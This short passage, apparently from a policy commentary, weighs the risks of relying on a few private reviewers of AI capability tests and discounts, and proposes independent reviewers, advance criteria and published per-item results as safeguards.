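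The rule also gives a lot of power to the few organisations that hold private tests and review discounts. They could make mistakes that nobody else can find, or come under pressure from a government or a client. Using two reviewers who don't depend on the same funder would help, as would publishing the criteria in advance and the result on each numbered item afterwards. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers about the questions, but without reviewers they would have to trust the developer, which wants to release the model, about the questions, the elicitation and the discount.
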